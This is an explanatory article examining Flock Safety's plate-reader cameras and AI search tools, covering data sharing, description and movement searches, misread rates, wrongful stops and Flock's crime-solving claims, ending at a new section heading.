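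The ACLU had raised the same concern about the default contract a year earlier. That contract lets Flock share plate data with federal agencies even when local police have opted out, according to a summary of the ACLU's findings in Ban the Cams' *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out* (2025). Flock's standard terms have allowed it to disclose footage when the law requires it or when the company believes in good faith that disclosure is reasonably necessary, for example in an emergency. Many technology companies reserve similar powers, and the clause isn't evidence that Flock has used them. But a city that wants the final say over disclosure needs to negotiate the clause, since changing the sharing settings won't remove it.

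The standard terms have also given Flock a permanent right to use and distribute anonymised data, meaning data stripped of anything that could identify a person. An hourly count of cars at a junction is fairly harmless, but a record of one car's journeys is much harder to make anonymous. Even without the plate, a trip from the same house to the same office every morning will often identify the driver. How much this right matters therefore depends on what Flock keeps after removing the plate, which the word "anonymised" alone doesn't specify.

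Federal agencies may not need Flock's customers if they can buy plate data elsewhere. The FBI has a $36 million plan to buy nationwide plate reader access. A vendor that gathers its own scans, such as from cameras on repossession trucks, could sell access without cities' permission. Stanley notes that ICE was already using a plate database run by Flock's competitor Motorola in 2019, and that it got some of its results by asking friendly local officers to run searches on its behalf.

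## What AI adds to plate reading

The Texas officer who searched 83,000 cameras for one woman didn't need any recent AI, because national lookup works from a complete plate number. US police have had plate-reading cameras since the late 1990s, as Marlow told the Senate subcommittee.

Marlow thinks AI has turned plate readers into something new, while Flock mostly advertises AI as a way for detectives to speed up work they already do. Which description fits depends on whether a search starts with a known car, a crime, or neither.

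### From plates to descriptions

To describe a vehicle, software has to learn what each make and model looks like from labelled pictures, whereas reading a plate only requires telling a few dozen characters apart. Flock Safety says in *Understanding Flock’s Testing and Development Program* that it had to build a new algorithm when Tesla's Cybertruck came out, because nothing like it had been on the road before. 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* reported that freelancers in the Philippines do some of the labelling, classifying images of vehicles and people in the US.

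This training produces the vehicle fingerprint, which officers can search by categories such as type and colour. Flock later let them search with a picture. On a webinar covered by Government Technology, Langley described a Texas agency whose footage showed only the side of a car. He said officers uploaded the image, narrowed the results to one car and made an arrest within minutes.

FreeForm, which Flock introduced in February 2025, takes a typed description instead. An officer enters something like "white F-150 with a ladder in the back", and the software returns images that seem to match, for the officer to check. In Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm*, an operator at Elk Grove's police department says that FreeForm can bring up three cars where the operator might otherwise have looked through 6,000 images. That comparison doesn't measure how often the software leaves out the right car.

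Description searches are most useful when police don't have a plate number. The Daily Wire's *What's Going On With Flock Cameras?* describes a shooting that killed two people. The city's ordinary cameras showed a man rushing to a Chevy Cruze, but the footage was too grainy to read the plate, so police turned to Flock's cameras, which they can search by description. In this case and in the search for the grey Nissan in Providence, AI helped police find a particular car they already had reason to connect with a killing.

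### Searches for people

FreeForm can also search for people, though Flock says this works only on video cameras and that plate readers "never allow People FreeForm". TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, which describes Wired's reconstruction of the search interface, also says that searching for people requires a full video camera. The interface warns officers that results may contain mistakes.

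A town that has only plate readers may still be able to search for people, because FreeForm can search video that other agencies, businesses and neighbouring properties share. Officers can also set an alert for a description, which works like a hot list. Unlike a plate, which should belong to one car, a description such as "man in a blue shirt and a cowboy hat" may fit many people.

Police have used the tool this way at least hundreds of times, according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*. The searches included "heavy-set male with a black and white hat" and "person on skateboard", and some covered many hundreds of cameras. Some searches mentioned the person's race or signs of political affiliation.

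Most of these searches, including some of the political ones, could be based on a witness's description. If a robber drives off in a white truck with a Trump sticker, the sticker is a good way to find the truck. But an officer could run the same search to list a candidate's supporters, and the software can't reliably distinguish the two uses.

Flock's moderation policy is supposed to limit searches to objective criteria. Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* reports that the company denies anyone can search by race, ethnicity, religion or nationality, but argues that officers can still describe someone's skin colour, hair or tattoos. A query in a log doesn't by itself show that the search went through, since the filter may have blocked it.

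Flock has run some of the most provocative searches itself. *Flock City PD* (Koebler, 2026) reports that a fake police department owned by the company searched real cameras for a Star of David, a "coexist" sticker and a white truck with a Trump sticker, apparently to show police which searches to avoid. Have I Been Flocked's *Who Is Flock Intelligence?* identifies another Flock-affiliated account in police logs from Dunwoody, Georgia. The account made 606 searches in five months, many of them about political expression.

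The Dunwoody account first appeared in August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) reports that Flock launched a natural-language search tool, also called Flock Intelligence, that month. The account may well have belonged to staff testing the product, since the obvious way to test a filter is to enter searches it should block. But they could have tested it on staged footage instead of a city's cameras. Flock could also disclose which of the 606 searches its filter blocked, which would be better evidence than the policy.

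### Searches that start with movements

Detectives investigating a series of burglaries can enter the places and times into a multi-location search, which lists the vehicles that cameras recorded at more than one of them. Flock Safety describes this in a brochure as linking a suspect vehicle to several crime scenes. A convoy search finds vehicles that cameras often record together. The second vehicle may belong to an accomplice, or equally to a colleague who drives the same way to work or a friend from church.

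Flock added three automatic analyses in 2025, which it described in Flock Safety's *The Future of Investigations* (2025):

- Plate Swap Insights flags a plate that cameras have recorded on more than one vehicle in the past 30 days.
- Hotlist Hotspot Insights shows where hot-list matches are most frequent, so that commanders can decide where to send patrols.
- Multi-State Insights alerts police when "suspect vehicles have been detected in multiple states".

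The ACLU objected to the multi-state alerts in July. In *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, Stanley (2025) argued that Flock had gone from helping police investigate suspicions to generating them. He took "suspect vehicles" to mean vehicles that Flock's algorithm flags as suspicious because of their movements.

Stanley wrote that Flock was "apparently" analysing driving patterns, in which case the alert could flag a salesman with customers in three states. But Flock's phrase could also mean vehicles that police already suspect, and a detective would then merely learn that a wanted car had crossed a state line. Flock's description is too vague to show whether Stanley was right.

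Stanley's complaint about secrecy is sound either way, because the public doesn't know what rule triggers the alert, what data Flock used to develop that rule or how often the alert is wrong. He also worried that an algorithm trained on past criminal records would treat drivers from heavily policed neighbourhoods as more suspicious. That could happen, though he had no evidence about how Flock trained its algorithm.

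Plate Swap Insights is easier to defend than flagging drivers for traveling through several states, which is normal. Seeing the same plate on two different cars is unusual in itself and suggests that the plate was either stolen or misread.

### From a plate to a person

Officers have traditionally had to look up a plate in other records to find out who drives the car. Nova, a platform that Flock Safety (2025) announced along with these analyses, links a plate scan to police files, public records and commercial data about people. Flock had also considered including personal information that hackers had stolen and leaked, but dropped the idea after 404 Media reported it.

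Flock says officers can often get similar information in other ways, and that having it in one system adds "a crucial layer of transparency and accountability". It said Nova had already helped a detective identify leads and confirm suspects in cases of internet crimes against children. But *License Plate Reader Company Flock Is Building a Massive People Lookup Tool*, a 404 Media story reposted by Poliverso, reports that when reporters asked where the data came from, the company said some of that information was proprietary. It is hard for a council to hold police accountable for using data if it doesn't know the source.

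The claim that officers could get the information anyway also leaves out the effort involved. A detective will save a background check that takes an afternoon for people who seem worth the time, but if it takes one click, the detective can check everyone whose car was on the street.

OS Investigate, which Flock originally called Nightshift, goes further. Wired reported on it in August 2026 after finding its code through Flock's public login pages. Gizmodo's *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates* explains that the reporters and an independent researcher rebuilt a mock-up of the interface without accessing the tool itself. They could see the forms and prewritten prompts, but not the model's instructions or the checks on Flock's servers. The code therefore shows what Flock designed the tool to let officers ask, but not which requests the system would answer.

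The tool has 69 prewritten prompts, which officers can edit before running. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* reports that 19 of the prompts Wired examined focus on patterns, and 14 need no plate, name or physical description. The officer enters a place, a period and a kind of behaviour, and gets back people or vehicles that fit. The tool asks for a reason, but doesn't seem to require any particular length or detail. It filters out buses, lorries, trailers and company vans, which leaves mostly private cars.

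Some of the prompts could be quite useful. One looks for likely witnesses by finding the vehicles that cameras recorded most often in a neighbourhood over the last 14 days. Another maps the homes of people arrested more than twice in two years and calls for a "workup" on three of them, a background check that can include a person's date of birth, vehicles, police records, contact details, relatives and online accounts. The three may never have been convicted, and the prompt doesn't start with a new crime that any of them might have committed.

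Marlow told Wired that the wording of a prompt also matters, because asking the software whether it sees any criminal patterns may get a different answer from telling it to find some. The instruction implies that there are patterns to find, even though the correct answer to the question might be "no".

Flock told Wired that OS Investigate was still in development with a small group of police partners and that its features might change before any wider release. The company also said the tool was separate from its plate readers and works across information that agencies "already have access to". It didn't dispute the features Wired described. If the tool uses scans from the same cameras, the separation makes little difference to drivers, and a council that approved cameras for finding stolen cars could later discover that new software had given the scans another use.

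### Three shops in three days

One OS Investigate prompt searches for vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. A gang of shoplifters might do that, but so might anyone running errands.

SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number* reports that 293 plate readers in Oakland, California, made more than 638 million reads in 2025, or about 6,000 per reader a day. Suppose a city has 100,000 private cars in use and ten shops, each with one plate reader on the road outside. At Oakland's rate, each reader would make about 18,000 reads in three days. If each car that passes a reader does so twice on average in that time, the reader would record about 9,000 different cars, or 9% of the city's total.

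Suppose too that passing one shop doesn't change a driver's chance of passing another. Each car then has about a 5.4% chance of passing at least three of the ten shops, so the search returns about 5,400 cars. If five of them belong to shoplifters, more than 99.9% belong to innocent people.

Real traffic would change the number. Shops tend to be close together, so drivers who pass one often pass the next, which would probably make the list longer. Cameras at the entrances to the car parks would make it shorter, because they wouldn't record everyone driving by. The result also depends heavily on how much the officer already knows:

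| Search in the invented city | Innocent cars returned |
|---|---|
| Any three of the ten shops, at any time in three days | About 5,400 |
| Three particular shops, at any time in three days | About 73 |
| Three particular shops, each during the half-hour of a theft | Probably none |

In the last search, each camera records about 125 cars in the half-hour. Even if all the traffic came from only 10,000 local cars, the expected number appearing in all three half-hours by chance would be about 0.02. A car that appears in all three is therefore a very good lead, unless its driver had an ordinary reason to be there each time, such as working for the chain that owns the shops.

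Stanley asked whether any movement pattern typical of criminals wouldn't also match far more innocent people. A pattern like "visits several shops" probably would. But when police know when and where the crimes happened, searching movement records can be more precise than relying on a witness's description.

None of these searches strictly needs AI, since an ordinary database can count how many shops a car passed. With AI, an officer can search in plain English without knowing how to write a database query, and can choose from dozens of suggested searches. I think Marlow is right that searching for suspects without a crime is fundamentally different from checking plates against a hot list. But a law aimed only at "AI" could miss such searches, which would be covered, however the software worked, if the law required officers to name a particular crime.

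Short retention periods would limit only some of these searches. If scans were kept for seven days, the 14-day search for witnesses would lose half its data, but the three-day search for shoppers would work as before. The 48-hour limit in the ACLU's model bill would cut the shopper search to two days.

### Video, drones and sound

OS Investigate can also use case files, emergency dispatch logs and ballistics results, and Flock sells other equipment that could supply more data. Its Condor video cameras can zoom in on people and follow them. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reports that a researcher found feeds anyone could watch without a password, then filmed himself in front of several of the cameras on a bike path in Georgia. Flock's drones carry their own plate readers and can fly to the site of a plate-reader alert. Langley says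 drones are the company's fastest-growing business.

Flock's Raven sensors listen for gunshots. In October 2025 the company announced that they would also listen for "human distress", and its advertisements showed police being alerted to screaming. Flock dropped the feature in July 2026 after a public backlash.

Another product, FlockOS, puts the feeds on one screen. BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* quotes a police major's statement on Flock's website that officers "tracked" some suspects' vehicles "across the city". Flock has long said that its cameras can't track individuals. That may be true of a single camera, but it poorly describes what police can do with the whole system.

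### What police can use now

| Tool | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Plate reading and the vehicle fingerprint | In general use |
| FreeForm | On sale, and police have used it |
| Multi-location and convoy searches | On sale, but it's unclear how often police use them |
| Plate Swap, Hotspot and Multi-State Insights | Advertised as available from March 2025, but it's unclear how often police use them |
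| Nova | On sale after early trials |
| OS Investigate | In testing with a small group of police agencies |
| "Human distress" detection | Advertised, then dropped |

It's fair to call this an "AI-sorted database" if that means software labels vehicles by make, colour and other features so that police can search for them, but misleading if it suggests that AI already ranks every driver in the country by how suspicious they seem. OS Investigate comes closest to that, and its tests are limited. Flock says it doesn't use facial recognition, though 404 Media's *Flock* page reports that another company has pitched police on adding it to Flock's cameras.

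Nobody outside Flock appears to have published an accuracy test of FreeForm, the movement searches, Nova or OS Investigate. The ACLU argued in March 2024 that communities should reject surveillance products whose makers won't allow independent evaluation. Since then, reporters have read search logs and reconstructed interfaces, and hackers have extracted software from a camera. Their work has revealed a lot about the tools' purpose but very little about their accuracy.

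San Jose's experience with Raven, Flock's gunfire detector, is a good reason to check the company's accuracy claims. Flock had claimed 90% accuracy, but only half of the alerts were confirmed as gunfire in the city's figures from February 2023. By July, after Flock recalibrated the sensors, the share had risen to 81%.

Testers could run FreeForm on footage in which they already know every vehicle, and count how many matching cars it finds and misses. They could also try searches that Flock says it blocks. For the movement searches, police departments could record how many vehicles each search returned, how many drivers officers then investigated, and how many of those drivers they charged.

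## How often the cameras are wrong

Outsiders have measured Flock's plate reading more often than its newer AI tools, but the published figures are wildly different. Langley says officers question fewer than one alert in a million, while police in Roseville, California, found that 71% of theirs were wrong. Part of the confusion is that four different kinds of error can send police after the wrong driver:

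- Misread character. The software takes a 7 for a 2, and the result happens to be a plate that police are looking for.
- Wrong state or plate type. The software gets the characters right but assigns the plate to another state, or takes a temporary plate for a permanent one.
- Bad hot-list entry. The plate really is on the list, but the entry is out of date or was a mistake from the start.
- Wrong conclusion. The scan is correct, but police infer something from it that it doesn't show.

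The camera's only errors are misreading a character, the state or the plate type. A stop caused by another kind of error may seem no different to the driver. In July 2023 police in Espanola, New Mexico, held two sisters at gunpoint after a Flock camera misread a digit, and held a teenager at gunpoint after officers entered the wrong information.

Both incidents are in the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). The firm searched news reports and court records and by July had found 27 cases since 2018 involving stationary plate readers. Machine errors caused about a third of them. Officers pointed guns at innocent people in nearly two-thirds. That share is probably lower among all wrongful stops, because a driver who gets a quick apology rarely makes the news. For the same reason, the number of wrongful stops is probably much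 higher than 27. The list has since grown to 37 entries, one of which is Roseville's statistics.

### How well the software reads plates

Flock has claimed accuracy of 93% to 99% at various times, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. Flock also says its cameras correctly read more than 96% of license plate characters in optimal conditions, according to a Business Insider article quoted in Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?*.

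A council that hears "96%" should ask whether Flock is counting characters or whole plates. If software reads each character correctly 96% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it reads a whole seven-character plate correctly only 75% of the time (0.96⁷). In practice the share of fully correct plates should be higher, because mistakes cluster on dirty or distant plates.

In 2021, the research firm IPVM independently tested Flock's readers and found that they got the state wrong in about one of ten reads and regularly misclassified the type and make of vehicles. The ACLU's "1 in 10" figure also refers to errors about the state, and doesn't mean that the cameras misread a tenth of all plate numbers. Flock disputed the testing and later retracted a statement about IPVM that the firm called false. IPVM also said that Flock had blocked it from buying more cameras to test. The result is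 five years old, and the software has surely changed. No newer independent test seems to have replaced it, largely because of Flock's own actions.

The best recent evidence comes from the Roseville Police Department, a Flock customer, which reviewed 1,427 alerts about stolen or felony vehicles and found that 1,011 were misreads and 416 were correct. The alerts date from 2023 and 2024, an average of about two a day. Records that Business Insider obtained show that the software confused N with V and 1 with 4, and missed some vehicles. A Flock product manager told the police he was "writing code as we speak" to improve the system, according to Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* (2026).

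Flock calls Roseville an unusual case. The company says the city used older hardware, wanted cameras facing the backs of vehicles, and mounted them higher and farther from traffic than Flock recommends. Filming from behind can't explain much, because Norfolk's Flock cameras do that too. Height, distance and old hardware are more plausible causes, since Flock's own analysis for the city found that vehicles far from a camera were sometimes blurry. But the analysis also listed trees and license plate frames as causes, and other cities have those too.

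A Flock machine learning director proposed that police get drivers to remove license plate frames that made an E look like an F, but the city refused. Flock says Roseville's cameras have improved significantly since then, but the police department disputes that. The 71% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the national rate, but nobody has published enough figures from other cities to provide a better one.

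The Institute for Justice found only one place that regularly publishes its errors, the Chicago suburb of Oak Park. In a typical reporting period, at least a third of the traffic stops that followed a Flock alert ended with police releasing the driver because of data problems. That figure can't be compared directly with Roseville's 71%, because it is a share of stops rather than alerts, and "data problems" can include outdated hot lists.

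### Why most alerts can be wrong when most scans are right

Suppose 100,000 cars pass a camera and police want ten of them. The software catches nine. It also mistakes one in 5,000 of the other 99,990 plates for a plate on the hot list. Police then get about 20 false alerts and nine true ones, so 69% of the alerts are wrong, even though the software handled 99.98% of the cars correctly.

This happens because cars that nobody is looking for outnumber wanted cars by about 10,000 to one. Even very rare mistakes can therefore produce more false alerts than correct ones.

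The example also fits Flock's lowest accuracy claim, 93%. At that rate, the software misreads about 7,000 plates in 100,000 scans, but only 20 of those misreads happen to match a plate on a list. The Institute for Justice calculates that 93% accuracy means well over a billion misreads a month across Flock's network. The arithmetic is correct, but only a small fraction of those misreads would cause false alerts. Misreads that match no list can still do harm, because police get no alert if the misread plate belongs to a wanted car, and a later search for the right plate may not find the scan.

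The share of false alerts changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Invented case, per 100,000 cars | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten wanted cars, as above | 9 | 20 | 69% |
| The same software in a quiet town with two wanted cars, both caught | 2 | 20 | 91% |
| Ten wanted cars and more cautious software, which catches seven and misreads one in 50,000 of the rest as a listed plate | 7 | 2 | 22% |

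Langley says Flock's software already withholds alerts when a plate reading is uncertain. In The Drive's *Flock's CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop*, he said that if the software has 99% confidence in most characters on a plate but only 80% in the last one, it stores the image and sends no alert. He wouldn't give the actual threshold. As the table shows, a stricter threshold prevents false alerts but misses some wanted cars, so knowing the number would help police decide whether that tradeoff is acceptable.

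Langley then put the figure at less than one in a million, which he described as alerts where an officer says, "I'm not sure if that's right." Roseville had 1,427 alerts, and 1,011 of them were misreads. At Langley's rate, it would take more than a billion alerts to produce that many. He was speaking about the present system, so a newer threshold may explain some of the difference. His figure also isn't a measured error rate, and it may include only the doubts that officers report to Flock. An officer who sees an obvious misread has little reason to report it.

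A few drivers also set off far more false alerts than everyone else. A car whose plate is one character away from a stolen car's can set off an alert at every camera it passes, every day. In the summer of 2024, a Sacramento police officer reported that Flock had sent six false alerts for one man's car because the software kept reading his 9 as an 8. The man said he would remove his plate cover, but another false alert soon followed. A dispatch supervisor in Roseville wrote that the staff had memorised his plate.

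### From a misread to a police dog

In April 2024, a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, misread the 7 on Brandon Upchurch's license plate as a 2, and the resulting number matched a stolen vehicle. Officers stopped him at gunpoint, and one released a police dog, which mauled him. They jailed him for several hours on charges of obstructing official business and resisting arrest. The charges were dismissed after it became clear that the plates were legitimate and the car was his, according to a summary of Business Insider's *A $7.5 billion cop-tech darling runs headfirst into human consequences*. Upchurch said he lost his job and his home because of his injuries. He sued the city and the officer and settled for $35,000.

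Mistakes like this still happen. In February 2026 police in Sherwood, Arkansas, held a couple at gunpoint over a misread digit while their six-week-old baby sat in the back of the car.

In October 2023, sheriff's deputies in Sedgwick County, Kansas, held an innocent couple at gunpoint after a Flock camera failed to tell a temporary plate from a permanent one.

### When the hot list is wrong

Better cameras wouldn't fix a bad hot-list entry. The most detailed count of such errors, for August and September 2025, is in the *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General. In those two months, officers confirmed 161 alerts as correct matches but then found that the cars weren't stolen. Alerts also led police to 337 stolen cars.

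Slashdot quotes a Futurism article that divided 161 by the sum of the two figures and calculated a 32.3% error rate for the department's cameras. Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* then attributed that rate to Flock's cameras. But the alerts came from Axon cameras inside police cars, and those cameras had read the plates correctly. The calculation also leaves out thousands of alerts that officers didn't act on, so nobody knows how many of those cars were stolen.

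404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* says that police pulled over 161 people, which may be close to the truth, but the inspector general didn't establish it. An officer can sometimes learn without stopping anyone, from a records check, that a car is no longer wanted. The inspector general's office also warned that its data were incomplete, and its categories add up to more than the 5,911 different plates that triggered alerts.

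The police department blamed most of these errors on other agencies and on owners who were slow to report that they had their cars back. Langley makes a similar complaint about the FBI's index, whose entries don't expire. A common example is a rental car that a customer returns late, after the company has reported it stolen.

Joel Feder, the car journalist who interviewed Langley for The Drive, had himself been stopped by police because of a faulty entry. In June 2026 he was driving a Range Rover that the manufacturer had lent him to review. An officer in Los Angeles County had entered an incomplete plate, 34DTM, in the FBI's index, and Feder's plate had the same characters plus a 10. Police in Plymouth, Minnesota, tracked the car for days, and then four officers surrounded Feder and his wife in a car park. Feder writes in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over Stolen Plates*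 that an officer told him police were tracking four other cars with similar plates around the state that week.

Langley told Feder that this "wasn't even a misread". The bad entry came first, but Flock's software still matched the two plates even though the photograph showed a 10 that the entry lacked, so it's too generous to Flock to blame only the police.

A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026) pointed out that a partial plate could have caused the same mix-up in the 1990s, but the alert might never have left Los Angeles because sending it further took so much work. A camera network removes that work, so one officer's typing error can trigger alerts on drivers in Minnesota.

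Correcting the error is harder than spreading it. Plymouth's police could tell Flock to suppress the alert, but only for their own department. Langley said the company didn't want to make that decision for Minneapolis. He suggested that entries in the FBI's index should expire unless the agency that made them renews them. He also suggested letting another agency challenge an entry, which would be removed if the first agency didn't defend it within a day or a week. Both ideas are good, and in the meantime Flock could show officers in Minneapolis that Plymouth had found the match to be wrong, while still leaving the decision to them.

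Police also keep their own hot lists in Flock, and reforming the FBI's index wouldn't fix errors in those. In April 2026 police repeatedly pulled over a driver in Cherry Hills, Colorado, because officers had put his plate on a Flock hot list by mistake. According to the Institute for Justice, the same thing had happened to two other Colorado drivers, in Jefferson and Boulder counties, in the previous eight months.

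### When the scan is right and the police are wrong

The longest jail terms in these cases came from correct scans. In October 2025 a Dodge Durango changed lanes on a Florida road, hit another vehicle and set off a chain of collisions that killed three people. The driver fled. Flock's cameras had recorded Lindsey Isaacs's black Durango in the area, and in April 2026 police arrested her on eight felony counts, including vehicular homicide.

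Almost all the other evidence pointed away from her, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). Investigators had found maroon paint on the struck vehicle. A witness had described a maroon car and given a partial plate that didn't match hers, and her car had no visible damage. Yet the State of Florida's *State's Motion to Intervene and Response to Petition for Writ of Replevin* (2026), which opposed returning her car, began its account of that night with "a black Dodge Durango".

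Isaacs spent 13 days in jail. Her lawyer then used an analysis of times and distances to show that police had the wrong car. Prosecutors dropped the charges and announced another arrest, according to Fox 35 Orlando's *New suspect charged after wrongful arrest in deadly Flagler County crash*. Isaacs is suing the Florida Highway Patrol, according to the station's *Florida Woman wrongly arrested for deadly hit-and-run shares experience*. She also testified at the Senate hearing in September.

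San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking in November 2025. They had no plate number, so they searched Flock by the car's description and found the wrong red Alfa Romeo. Ars Technica's *Man jailed for a month* (2026) reports that Hugo Parra, a passenger in that car, was wearing a white hoodie, while police wanted a man in a grey one. They arrested him and the two other people in the car, and he spent nearly a month in jail. The scan's timestamp put the car five miles from the crime when it happened, which Parra's lawsuit argues police should have noticed.

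Flock can fairly say its cameras worked in both cases, and the San Diego scan was even evidence of Parra's innocence. But Flock sells description searches as a way to find suspects when police have no plate number. A photograph with a time and place looks more conclusive than it is, because the results can include every similar car in the area.

### What checking can prevent

Roseville's experience is alarming as a test of cameras and reassuring as a test of police procedure. The department says that none of its 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest. When an alert comes in, its staff have to do the following:

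1. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the plate on the hot list.
2. The dispatcher asks the agency that listed the plate whether it still wants the vehicle.
3. Officers find the car, read the actual plate and confirm it with the dispatcher.
4. They stop the car only after the department confirms that there is still an active criminal violation.

Comparing the plates would have spared Upchurch, since his had a 7 where the stolen car's had a 2. It also prevents mistakes about the state or type of plate if the officer checks those details. In Plymouth, officers saw the extra 10 on Feder's plate but didn't know what it meant, so calling California would have helped more than checking the plate again.

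The call to the listing agency is the step that catches outdated entries, if someone there looks up the case and doesn't just read the entry back. The call wouldn't have helped much in Cherry Hills if the officers who made the mistake also answered the phone. They needed to take the plate off the list after the first wrongful stop.

None of these steps would have kept Isaacs or Parra out of jail, because police had found the car they were searching for and misjudged what that proved. To avoid jailing them, detectives needed to compare the time and place of the scan with those of the crime, and to take the paint, the clothing and the partial plate seriously.

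Many departments require less verification than Roseville does. Los Angeles police policy requires only that officers "attempt to verify" records before an investigative stop. A failed attempt can have severe consequences, because officers there often respond to an alert by calling for backup and ordering people out of the car with guns drawn. In the inspector general's review, they used these high-risk tactics in 46 of the 68 stops that ended in arrests.

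Flock also tells officers to verify alerts, but it can't make them do it. Roseville's procedure is the department's own policy, and officers in Los Angeles work under a weaker rule.

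## Whether the cameras solve or prevent crime

A system that sometimes sends police after the wrong driver could still be worth having if it solved or prevented enough crime. Flock and its police customers tend to say it does both. But more arrests, more solved crimes and less crime are different results, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

The cameras' effect on arrests is the easiest to test, because researchers can count how many arrests officers make with and without them. Their effect on solved crimes is harder to test. Jalopnik's *5,000 Flock Cameras Cover Atlanta, Yet The Police Are Resolving Fewer Crimes* explains that the FBI counts a crime as cleared when police arrest and charge someone and pass the case to prosecutors, or when something such as the suspect's death prevents an arrest they could otherwise have made. Clearing a crime doesn't require a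 conviction, so the wrongful arrest of Lindsey Isaacs in Florida could have counted. Police may also use a scan in a case they would have cleared anyway. And because the clearance rate is a share of reported crimes, it can rise without more arrests if fewer people report crimes.

To show that the cameras reduce crime, a researcher has to estimate how much crime there would have been without them. The researcher should also check whether crime rose in the next town, in case the thieves went there instead.

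### Flock's claim about a tenth of reported crime

In February 2024 Flock Safety announced in *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* that it helps solve 700,000 crimes a year. The announcement was still on its website in 2026. The number comes from a white paper by two Flock employees. They consulted two criminologists, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University and Richard Helfers of the University of Texas at Tyler, according to IPVM's *Flock exploiting the use of academics in study, reports 404 Media*.

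Flock Safety's *How many crimes do automated license plate readers (ALPRs) solve anyway* outlines the method:

1. From April to June 2023, Flock surveyed its customers about the crimes they had solved with its cameras.
2. It left out minor offences and any data that didn't meet its criteria, which left 123 respondents. (Forbes gives the number of customers as 246.)
3. It combined the answers with FBI crime data and used regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity varies with others, to see what went along with more camera-assisted clearances.
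4. It applied the results to all its customers and got a total of more than 700,000 crimes, or roughly 10% of reported crime nationwide.

None of these steps estimates how many of the crimes police would have solved without Flock. The extrapolation also assumes that the 123 respondents are typical of all customers, although departments that like the cameras may be more willing to answer and to keep count.

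In Forbes' *Flock Installed AI Cameras In This Small City* (2024), six criminal justice academics criticised the study or Flock's use of it. Jeffrey Fagan of Columbia University doubted that it "would survive peer review". Nhan himself said he "would have done things much differently", according to 404 Media's *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*. Techdirt's *Studies Show Flock’s ALPRs Reduce Crime… So Long As Flock Controls* (2024) reports that Flock had brought him and Helfers in late.

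Nhan then dropped plans for a statistical follow-up because he found police departments' records too varied and incomplete for meaningful analysis. This is a serious problem for the 10% claim, which depends on what police departments told Flock about their own cases.

The white paper's other main result is that one more camera per sworn officer is associated with a 9.1% higher clearance rate, according to Police1's *Study validates impact of Flock Safety’s LPR technology on crime clearance rates*. A department with 100 officers would need 100 more cameras to add one per officer, costing around $300,000 a year. The result is only a correlation, and a department that can afford that many cameras may also have more detectives.

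### What Flock claims in 2026

Flock's newer, bigger survey has answers from nearly 700 agencies in 43 states. Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026) estimates that the company's technology assisted in 20% of the cases its customers cleared in 2025 and supported about a million investigations. The 20% comes from 307 agencies' own estimates. Flock weighted these by the agencies' FBI figures so that large departments counted for more, but weighting doesn't make the underlying estimates more accurate.

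The new figures are hard to reconcile with the old ones. Flock puts its customers' share of national crime at a little over 40%. If it assisted in 20% of their cleared cases, it helped with about 8% of cleared cases nationwide. Flock also says most reported crimes go unsolved, so it would have helped solve around 4% or less of reported crime, not 10%. The two surveys may not cover the same offences, which could explain part of the gap. Either way, Flock seems to have fallen well short of the goal Langley described to Police1 of helping to solve 25% of reported US crime by the end of 2025.

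The million investigations include cases in which police only ran a search, and Flock calls the figure a "directional" estimate. Langley seems to have treated them all as solved crimes when he told Joel Feder that a 30% drop would mean 300,000 fewer crimes solved a year.

Flock also estimates that its technology helps find about 10,000 missing people a year. It recalculated the figure 1,000 times with different mixes of agencies and got results from 8,000 to 19,600. The recalculation tests how much the estimate depends on which agencies responded, but it can't correct for agencies crediting Flock with finding people they would have found anyway.

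### San Marino and other success stories

Flock's advertising has often cited results from individual cities. Its cameras went up in San Marino, a wealthy town in Los Angeles County, in June 2020. The town had seven residential burglaries from January to May 2021, compared with 32 in the same months of 2020, a fall of nearly 80%. Flock promoted the result and claimed that overall crime in the town had fallen by 70%.

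Forbes compared whole years instead. San Marino had 60 residential burglaries in 2019, before the cameras, and 63 in 2023. Serious offences went from 230 to 231. The town also had more burglaries than usual in early 2020, with 32 in five months compared with about 25 at the 2019 rate, which made the later drop look larger. The police chief, John Incontro, told Forbes that the 70% claim wasn't accurate, though he said the cameras had helped his officers find suspects and rule out false leads.

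The yearly totals show why five months in one small town is poor evidence. They don't prove that the cameras had no effect, because burglaries might have risen further without them.

In Dayton, Ohio, Flock credited its cameras with a 43% fall in crime in one neighbourhood between 2018 and 2020. The cameras arrived in March 2020, so they could explain at most the 28% fall from 2019 to 2020, and the months compared included the first pandemic lockdowns. When Forbes asked about a later rise in crime in Fort Worth, Texas, a Flock spokesperson blamed disruptions such as the pandemic. That may be right, but the pandemic could also have caused some of the falls that Flock advertised.

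David Richardson, a police lieutenant in Lexington, Kentucky, thought the cameras would help officers solve cases faster, but didn't expect them to have a demonstrable effect on crime rates. His department doesn't record how long it takes to identify a suspect, so it can't check whether the cameras speed up cases.

### Trials with readers on patrol cars

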